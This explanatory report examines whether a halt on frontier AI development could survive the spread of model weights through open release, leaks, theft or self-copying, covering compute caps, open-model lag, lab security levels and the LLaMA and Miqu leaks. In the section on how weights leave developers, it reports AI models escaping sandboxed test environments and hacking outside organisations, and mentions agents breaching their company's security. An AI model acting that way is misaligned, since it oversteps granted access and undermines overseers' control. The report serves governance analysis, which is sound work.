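# Halting AI development after frontier model weights have leaked or spread

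## What would a halt control, and what does it mean for weights to spread?

A halt on frontier AI development is an enforced stop, national or international, to the training of AI models more capable than those that already exist. Its advocates want time, mainly to work out how people could keep control of systems smarter than themselves. A halt binds the developers and states that obey it, which are called its compliant actors. Someone outside the halt who has a copy of a strong model could run it and perhaps improve it while the compliant actors stand still. One objection to a halt is that it would then restrain only the people most inclined to be careful. The strength of this objection depends on some fairly technical matters, beginning with what a copy of a model is.

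### Weights, training and inference

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it has learned from data. Present systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can reliably tell from the weights why a model made a particular choice.

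Training sets a model's weights. The developer's computers run the model on a piece of data, measure how far off its output was, shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat this over an enormous body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. Most of a model's general ability comes from the first stage, pre-training. In post-training, the developer trains the resulting base model further, by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference and doesn't change the weights.

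Training needs a large cluster because the chips work on one job together and must keep exchanging their corrections to the weights over fast links. Cluster size is usually measured in Nvidia H100s, chips that each perform 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format and about twice that in an 8-bit one. Sixteen H100s working in 8-bit at half their peak speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which those sixteen chips would need about six years to perform. Two thousand H100s at the same efficiency would finish in two and a half weeks.

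Training a model produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model without pre-training it, and inference takes far fewer chips than training. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so a developer can lose control of its weights without noticing. The file does not include the training data, the code or the method used to make the model.

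### What a halt would act on

A draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 describes what a halt might involve in more detail than most proposals. They work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI believes that building a superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other states to join. People could keep using existing AI models, but the agreement would restrict making better ones.

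The central restriction is a cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they use the number of operations as a proxy.

| Training compute | What the draft requires | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Nothing | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only | 7.3 days to 2 years |
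| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibition | More than 73 days |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition | More than 2 years |

The 7.3-day and two-year figures come from the draft, and the 73-day figure follows from the same arithmetic. The draft allows exceptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Developers had already trained models with more compute than these caps allow. Besides DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the caps low as a buffer against better algorithms. The separate cap on post-training matters most for weights that have spread. The draft defines post-training to include any training of a model older than the agreement, whoever does it, and such training falls under the tighter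 limit of 10²³ FLOP.

Inspectors can enforce a cap on operations only as far as they can monitor the chips. The draft therefore requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a job together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The limit is a compromise that spares hobbyists but makes a prohibited run on undeclared chips very slow. A lower limit would be harder to police. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that those under 100 may be quite difficult to find. They would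 still consider lowering the limit to eight H100s.

Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would have cameras and readings of power use and network traffic, and could rerun a sample of the declared jobs. They would need to distinguish inference on existing models from the training of new ones, which is feasible partly because training needs much faster links between chips. This task changes if models that can cause harm through inference alone are already in circulation. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. The draft extends the monitoring to chip factories, so that new chips do not go missing on the way to their buyers.

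The draft agreement also restricts research, which its authors call regrettable but necessary. They rely on an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed cap on operations would permit stronger models every year, and the size of cluster worth monitoring would shrink just as fast until it reached consumer computers. The draft therefore bars work on markedly better general training methods, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. If states or groups go ahead regardless, signatories could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military action. The authors describe their thresholds as guesses that need further study, and acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

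The word "pause" also covers milder measures. A company can pause by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a long-running model after failures that its tests had not caught, and later restored limited access. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach by the company's own AI agents had forced it to pause model training. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", of 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the field deliberately. The blogger thezvi reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that its signatories did not ask for a slowdown now. In a September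 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a common pace among themselves. None of these measures is an enforced stop, and a holder of weights who had signed nothing would be free to ignore them all.

### How weights leave their developer

Weights spread when they pass out of their developer's control. The simplest route is open release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, making the model "open-weight". Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that many of the best Chinese models are open while most American frontier models are closed. Open models have so far trailed the best closed ones, by a gap that several groups measure. Because open release is public, a government enforcing a halt at least knows which model was released and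 when.

Weights can also leak after a developer shares them with a limited group, such as selected researchers or customers who run the model on their own machines. If one of them passes the file on, far more people end up with the model than the developer chose to share it with.

In a theft, the developer never meant the weights to leave. An outsider breaks into the network, or an employee carries them out. The thief may well take a model stronger than any publicly available one and has good reason to keep quiet, so a halt could begin without anyone who is complying knowing that the thief has the weights. The research organisation RAND grades developers' security against theft on five levels, SL1 to SL5, according to how capable an attacker it can withstand.

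Finally, a model could copy itself by sending its own weights to a computer that its developer does not control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found that several of its Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations. The Center for AI Safety does not report that any weights left either company. Breaking out of a sandbox is one step in self-copying, but a model would also have to move a very large file to a machine with enough chips to run it.

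A model's abilities can also spread without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which transfers some of the other model's abilities. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of doing this to US models. Better security for the weight file would not prevent distillation, and its effects would remain even if a stolen file were recovered. The spread of weights is a narrower category, in which the recipient has the original model.

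### Using a model and developing it further

Once weights have spread, anyone who holds them can run the model as it is (inference) or develop it so that it can do new things. A halt affects these two uses differently. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list restricting training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that authorities may need, depending on how advanced AI already is. They point out that if dangerous models already exist, controls on new training become much less relevant and governance has to concentrate on inference.

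The MIRI draft would restrict AI development but not the use of existing models. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of their weights would be public by the time an agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from running these models but feasible to stop large modifications through post-training. They could accept continued use because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much just by running. Allowing use would be riskier if stronger models were in circulation.

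The line between using a model and developing it is not sharp. Light fine-tuning that strips out a model's safeguards takes little computation and may add no new skill, though it makes existing skills available for harm. Better tools or instructions can improve what a model achieves without changing its weights. Sustained post-training is closer to development, and AI agents can now do some of that work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model's performance. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best system scored 23.2%. By August, Intology's agent Locus had reached 44.7% using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Intology also reports that, with more computing power, Locus produced versions that together surpassed the official human-tuned release of Qwen3-1.7B. That model has 1.7 billion weights, at most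 a hundredth as many as a frontier system, so the result is stronger evidence that post-training can be automated than that someone holding a frontier model's weights could greatly improve it.

### The claim in four premises

Some of the worry about diffusion comes from people who favour a halt. Barnett and colleagues write that limiting access to models is essential to most plans, because proliferation could make the models impossible to control. A later paper, *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models, the spread of hardware and continued progress in algorithms as ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The claim examined here, that a halt fails once frontier weights have spread, is stronger and rests on four premises.

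1. Copies cannot be recalled. Once weights are beyond the developer's control, nobody can retrieve every copy or make the copies stop working.
2. A holder can improve the model without the compliant actors, and so without their chips, their staff or any new discoveries of theirs.
3. The improvement can reach dangerous capability. The case that worries advocates of a halt most is a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far greater AI capability within months or less, driven by AI improving AI.
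4. The halt cannot reach the holder, either because its authorities do not know of the holder or because they cannot stop the work in time.

"In time" refers to breakout time, which is how long a determined holder would need to get from the best available model to a dangerous one. Spread weights could shorten it because the holder starts from a finished model.

The argument needs all four premises to be true of the same holder. It would not be enough for thousands of hobbyists to be out of reach and some large state to have the chips, unless one actor combined the two. Whether a halt fails also depends on its aim. Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence until it can be built safely, potentially for decades, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" refers to an option to buy time. A halt that a holder eventually outran could fall short of the first aim but still buy time.

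## How far have frontier weights already spread?

By the end of 2026, anyone could download a model about as capable as the best closed models from roughly six months earlier. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a thief holds the weights of a current closed model, but the leading companies' defences are too weak to rule it out. The evidence on open release is fairly good because outsiders can test the open models, while the evidence on theft is thin and mostly indirect.

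### How far open models trail closed ones

There are two ways to measure how far open models are behind closed ones. The time lag is how long ago the best closed model was about as good as today's best open one. The capability gap is the difference between the scores of today's best closed and open models. When a closed developer releases a much stronger model, the capability gap widens immediately, but the time lag still grows by one day each day until a better open model comes out.

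Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed the best models overall by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the group took the highest-scoring open model and found the latest date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and four months is the average of these daily lags.

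The estimated lag depends heavily on what "significantly better" means, because the scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model in the data, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, the top of which is above the central score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a lenient test. If the open model's central score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

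| Model | Released | Weights | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Closed | 159.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | Closed | 156.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | Closed | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | Open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 148.2 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | Open | 146.6 |
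| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | Open | 146.5 |

All four open models in the table are Chinese. Kimi K2.6 scores between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and almost 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later. That gap is about a quarter of what closed models gained in the three years after the original GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and scored 126.

According to the same data, training Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly six times the limit MIRI's draft agreement would set for any training run. Repeating that training on sixteen H100s at half their peak speed would take more than eleven years, but anyone can download the finished model.

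*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyberattack skills, the only skills it examines. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives open and closed models the same tests, then counts the months between the release of an open model and that of an older closed model that performs about as well.

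The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from work for a technical person who knows little about security to work for experts, and each model had five attempts at every task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

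The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. Attacking one of them takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been at the frontier for cyber skills even when new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a particular hacking skill or just loses track during a long task.

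The two estimates overlap, but one covers many subjects and the other only one, and they measure the lag differently. Epoch AI averages it over five months, including the days spent waiting for the next open release, whereas AISI measures it on the day an open model comes out, when it is shortest. Epoch AI's method would probably give a longer lag for AISI's results. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

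Later measurements are mostly at the upper end of the range. A result dated 16 October 2026 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts open models six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the index, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best of them. A September test of how well models reason about furniture assembly from photographs gave a lag of about seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gave a shorter lag in June. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at that point, scored 60, so the capability gap was sizeable despite the short lag.

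Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compares the two kinds of benchmark and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a measured lag of four months would actually be nearly eight. This correction may be somewhat too large, because people who run private tests on Chinese models often use other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and those servers may run the models less well than the developer does.

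Test conditions are another problem. The newsletter Interconnects finds that the ECI lag has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, but considers such comparisons incomplete. The standard tests give a model a command line and a fixed amount of text, without the agent software that developers train their models to work in, which could shift the gap in either direction. A holder who cared about results would use the best tools available, so the tests may not show what that holder could do.

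By late 2026 the strongest independently assessed open models were GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged both "genuinely capable" of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. By contrast, they thought nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

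That is consistent with a lag of some months. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. An open model can be only a few months behind and still lack the capabilities gained in a jump like that. AISI says its July result does not predict whether open models will make the same jump.

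All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) covers one that is stronger than the models Anthropic sells. Anthropic calls it "Model 2" and describes it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and doesn't intend to release. The public frontier has also moved since the autumn measurements. In early December, thezvi named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*.

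On this evidence, open models seem to trail the best released models by about half a year, give or take a couple of months, and to trail the companies' in-house models by longer. If a halt began in December 2026, everyone would already have access to a model about as capable as the best ones released around the middle of 2026. Open models also get some of their ability through distillation from closed ones, so the lag might change once the closed developers stopped.

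### What the companies' security can withstand

Theft could remove the lag, or reverse it if the thief took an unreleased model. How likely that is depends on who the attacker is and how well the weights are protected. A RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sets out five security levels, which cover the following attackers.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
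| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The leading state hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state organisations, when the target is a top priority |

SL4 and SL5 cover much the same attackers and differ mainly in how much those attackers want the target. Frontier model weights would be an obvious candidate for top priority. RAND warned in the same report that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would take investment well beyond what companies seemed likely to make.

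On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company had immediately responded, according to the Reuters summary in Daily Sabah. The Financial Times also spoke to Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. Free Press Journal (2026) quotes her as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", far below what it would take to stop a state like China. OpenAI later described protecting its models as a core priority, with several layers of defence that use AI, according to a Greek summary in Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more and called the matter a national security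 issue on which companies and governments have to work together.

Anthropic's own account is similar to that of the two unnamed sources, who would be weak evidence by themselves. The company published a risk report on 14 August 2026, and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reviews its appendix on weight security. Anthropic's protections follow an internal standard called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. They are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently withstand those. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so a standard that excludes sophisticated ones fits the description "just below level 3" fairly well.

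Anthropic's report lists ten controls for protecting its model weights. Staff need a second person's approval to access the weights, only approved programs can run on the relevant machines, and administrators of the cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The company also limits how fast data can leave its network, because the weights are large files. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, for example, copying out a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days, giving defenders time to notice. The public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten controls and does not show which six, so outsiders can't tell how well any one of them works.

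Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies. Models' ability to attack is improving faster than defences are. And as companies close off easier ways to obtain a model's abilities, by checking who their customers are and making distillation harder, theft becomes more attractive.

Security has tightened somewhat since August. In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also said it had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was gradually replacing other companies' software components with its own. It is unclear whether the assessments behind the December story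 took these changes into account. The changes are close to Rosen's recommendations to cut systems off from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive material. She acknowledges that these measures could slow model development, which gives competing companies a reason to put them off.

Lab security seems to have changed little over a longer period. An older talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at SL2 to SL3 and estimated that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development along with massive investment. If that is roughly right, a determined state could probably steal the weights at the start of a halt in the next few years.

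Such a state is also the kind of holder that matters most to the claim that a halt fails. A criminal group that stole a frontier model might have few chips to run it on, but the organisations that can get past SL3 mostly belong to governments. Some of those governments have large clusters or could take over clusters owned by companies in their territory.

### Known cases, and what the silence is worth

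No developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest confirmed cases are leaks of models that developers had shared with a limited group, such as Meta's LLaMA in 2023, which was not at the frontier. The known espionage cases involve other kinds of secrets.

In the clearest case, a US court convicted a former Google software engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material on the company's AI technology and passing it to China. The Wall Street Journal's account, carried by Mint, describes documents rather than weights, but they could still help a rival train its own models.

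In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI employee under a federal recording statute with trying to record audio through a device hidden behind a television in a company conference room. Prosecutors have not accused him of stealing trade secrets or model weights, or of working for a foreign government. His lawyer called the allegations out of character. Security consultants who spoke to the Journal assume there are other cases, and one estimated that half a dozen go undetected for each one caught, but he offered no evidence. OpenAI was already training staff to expect approaches from spies, including strangers who start conversations at playgrounds.

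Outsiders have also gained access to AI companies' systems, though no one has publicly said that they reached the weights. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its cyber skills. The Week's *AI arms race* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating the access. Anthropic later said, according to a summary on rud.is, that the contractors could use the model but could not copy its weights. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two weeks by then.

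The absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. The public would probably hear of one only if the developer noticed it and chose to disclose it. Developers can miss such incidents: Anthropic found its models' escapes from test environments only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. They may also be reluctant to disclose a theft. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been preparing to sell shares at valuations above $1 trillion, which could discourage disclosure. A government that learned of a theft through spying might want to keep that quiet too.

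The fewer thefts become public, the less we learn from hearing of none. As an illustration, suppose you thought there was a 20% chance that somebody had stolen a frontier model by now. If 90% of such thefts became public, hearing of none should lower your estimate to about 2%. If only 30% became public, it should lower your estimate to about 15%. Nobody knows the real proportion, but for a theft by a capable state the lower figure seems closer.

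There is some evidence that states have the motive and the means to steal frontier weights. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that Chinese-linked hacking rose 150% in 2024, and lists break-ins at Microsoft and the US State Department. There is also more to gain from theft. Daily Sabah reports that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency described unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies as a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate one.

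Published Chinese models are still about half a year behind American frontier models. This is weak evidence that no Chinese developer has been working from a stolen American frontier model, since its published models might have caught up by now. But a state that had stolen a model for its own use, such as intelligence or weapons work, would have good reason to keep it out of any product that foreign institutes could download and test.

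## Why can't released or stolen weights be recalled?

The evidence for the first premise, that copies cannot be recalled, is strong. Copying is quick, nobody can prove that a copy has been deleted, and a copied model runs without any help from its developer. But this does not mean that many people have a copy, since a state that steals a model may keep it to itself for some time.

### How long a copy takes

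Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits). A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours.

The largest open models have since outgrown that figure. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives its size as 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight. Developers get files this small by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits and usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of a successor in early November. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that this model also has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each or 1.4 terabytes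 at half a byte.

| Model file | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett's round figure for top open models | 1 TB | 2.2 hours |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at half a byte per weight | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at two bytes per weight | 5.6 TB | 12.4 hours |

These times assume that the line runs at full speed. Even at half speed, anyone who started downloading as soon as the weights were released would finish before a developer who regretted the release two days later could stop them. They could then copy the file between drives without using the internet. Limits on how fast data can leave a developer's network, like Anthropic's, slow the first theft but not any copies the thief makes afterwards.

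### Why nobody can prove a deletion

If a developer agreed to delete a dangerous model, or a state agreed to give up one it had stolen, inspectors could compare the files with the original to confirm that they were the same model, then watch someone wipe them. But inspectors would also need to know that no other copy existed anywhere, and comparing files cannot show that.

Model weights are much harder to account for than chips, because nobody keeps a record of each copy made of a file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) bases much of its verification scheme on tracking chips through the supply chain, since few companies make them and inspectors can count them.

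Ordinary training makes it harder to verify that a developer has deleted its weights. As Barnett explains, developers run many instances of a frontier model's weights on different chips during training and save numerous checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive stages. A late checkpoint would be almost as useful as the finished model. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded every saved copy, someone might still be able to reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the chips give off. The developer could do this far more easily than an outsider, since it controls the hardware. Barnett concludes that verifiable deletion is "an unsolved problem", and that even a developer that had deleted everything might be unable to convince a rival state.

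The difficulty therefore starts when a developer trains a dangerous model, before anything has leaked. Barnett proposes that authorities monitor inference at any developer that has trained one, but accepts that the weights might have left before monitoring began. For known copies, Scher and Thiergart see promise in security strong enough to keep the weights inside one data centre, which inspectors would watch closely. That could work for a model that had never left, but it would not help with copies made earlier.

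Cryptographers have made progress on a related problem, which is letting a company prove that it has removed the influence of particular data from a model, a process called unlearning, without revealing the model's weights. In the method that *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes, the company commits to a cryptographic fingerprint of the altered weights, and every later use of the model must come with a proof that it matches the fingerprint. This shows which model produced a given output but not that the old weights are gone, and the paper puts their physical deletion outside its scope. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that one existing unlearning system cannot verify that the company has switched its users to the updated model.

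If these methods matured, they could help inspectors check that a monitored data centre was running only approved models, but they would not help with a computer whose owner did not intend to supply proofs.

### What happened after two leaks

The leak of Meta's LLaMA models shows how copies spread. Meta began offering the models, which had between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan a week later. The link was a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from each other, so there was no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that several torrents soon carried the model. Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny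 the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

Meta responded with copyright notices. On 20 March, a little over two weeks after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl, which it accused of hosting the model or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, the original and other users' copies of it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also warned users against uploading the weights. These measures probably made the model harder for casual users to find, but they could not remove it from the drives of people who had already downloaded it, and a torrent has no host to which Meta could send a notice.

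In the second case, the developer hardly tried to recall the model. In late January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tested it found that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner trace a file's source but did not stop the model from running. Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to take the files down. He joked that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no sign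 that the company planned to remove them.

miqudev's Hugging Face page for *miqu-1-70b* still listed the model's files in April 2025, the largest of them 48.8 gigabytes. Other people had also built on the model. In August 2026, Hugging Face still offered *miquliz 120b GGUF*, which merges Miqu with another model and carries a warning that it is "based on a leaked asset". It had been downloaded five times in the previous month.

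Hardly anyone wants that model now, presumably because much better ones are free to download. Leaked weights normally lose most of their importance within a year or two as developers release stronger models. If developers who complied with a halt stopped releasing them, a leaked frontier model would stay near the frontier for longer.

### What would differ for a far more valuable model

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks don't show how hard a developer or a government would try to recover a model worth a hundred times as much. Meta was already giving LLaMA to researchers for free, and Mistral said Miqu was out of date. If a current frontier model leaked, the authorities could prosecute the people who shared it, seize servers and press hosting companies to remove copies within hours.

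Stronger enforcement would reduce the number of copies, and so the chance that someone with a copy also has the chips and skill to develop the model further. Fewer people would also store a model with a very large file. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes, while Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up more than forty times as much.

The weights' value would also make the remaining holders harder to find, because they would keep the model offline. A thief could sell it or use it privately, and would gain little by posting it publicly. Enforcement would therefore work best against hobbyists and worst against criminals and states, who are more likely to do something dangerous with the weights.

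An open release leaves the authorities with even fewer options, because the developer has permitted copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, with extra conditions for large businesses, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A copyright notice like Meta's would have no obvious basis against someone who followed those terms. To eliminate the copies, a government would need a new law against having them, and it still couldn't check that people had complied.

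### When only one state has the copy

After a public release, thousands of people in many countries may have the file, and the authorities have no realistic way to identify them all. A state that steals the weights, however, may at first guard its copy as closely as the original owner did, because it has an advantage only while its rivals lack the same model.

Barnett thinks that if only a limited group had the weights, authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further. Checking that nobody in the group had already passed on a copy would still be extremely difficult. If a state had stolen the weights, other governments could negotiate with it, watch its data centres or threaten it, and they would have far fewer places to watch than after a public release. But they would first have to learn of the theft, and the state could deny it. If it admitted the theft and offered to delete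 the weights, it could not prove that it had deleted them, just as an honest developer could not.

A state also has to keep its copy secret over time. If it had a 10% chance each year of losing control of the copy, it would have a 41% chance of doing so within five years. If five states each had a copy and the same independent risk, the chance that at least one lost control within a single year would also be 41%. Nobody knows the real rate, which would depend partly on how the state used the model. Keeping the model in one sealed data centre would be fairly safe but would limit its usefulness. Giving it to the armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies would put copies on more machines, within reach of more people.

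### What happens to the safeguards

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block accounts, fix faults and withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer loses each of these powers over a copy once someone has downloaded it. If researchers discovered a dangerous use of Kimi K3, Moonshot could correct the next version, but existing copies would still work as before. A developer would have to tie weights to approved hardware, or make them resist modification, before they were released or stolen.

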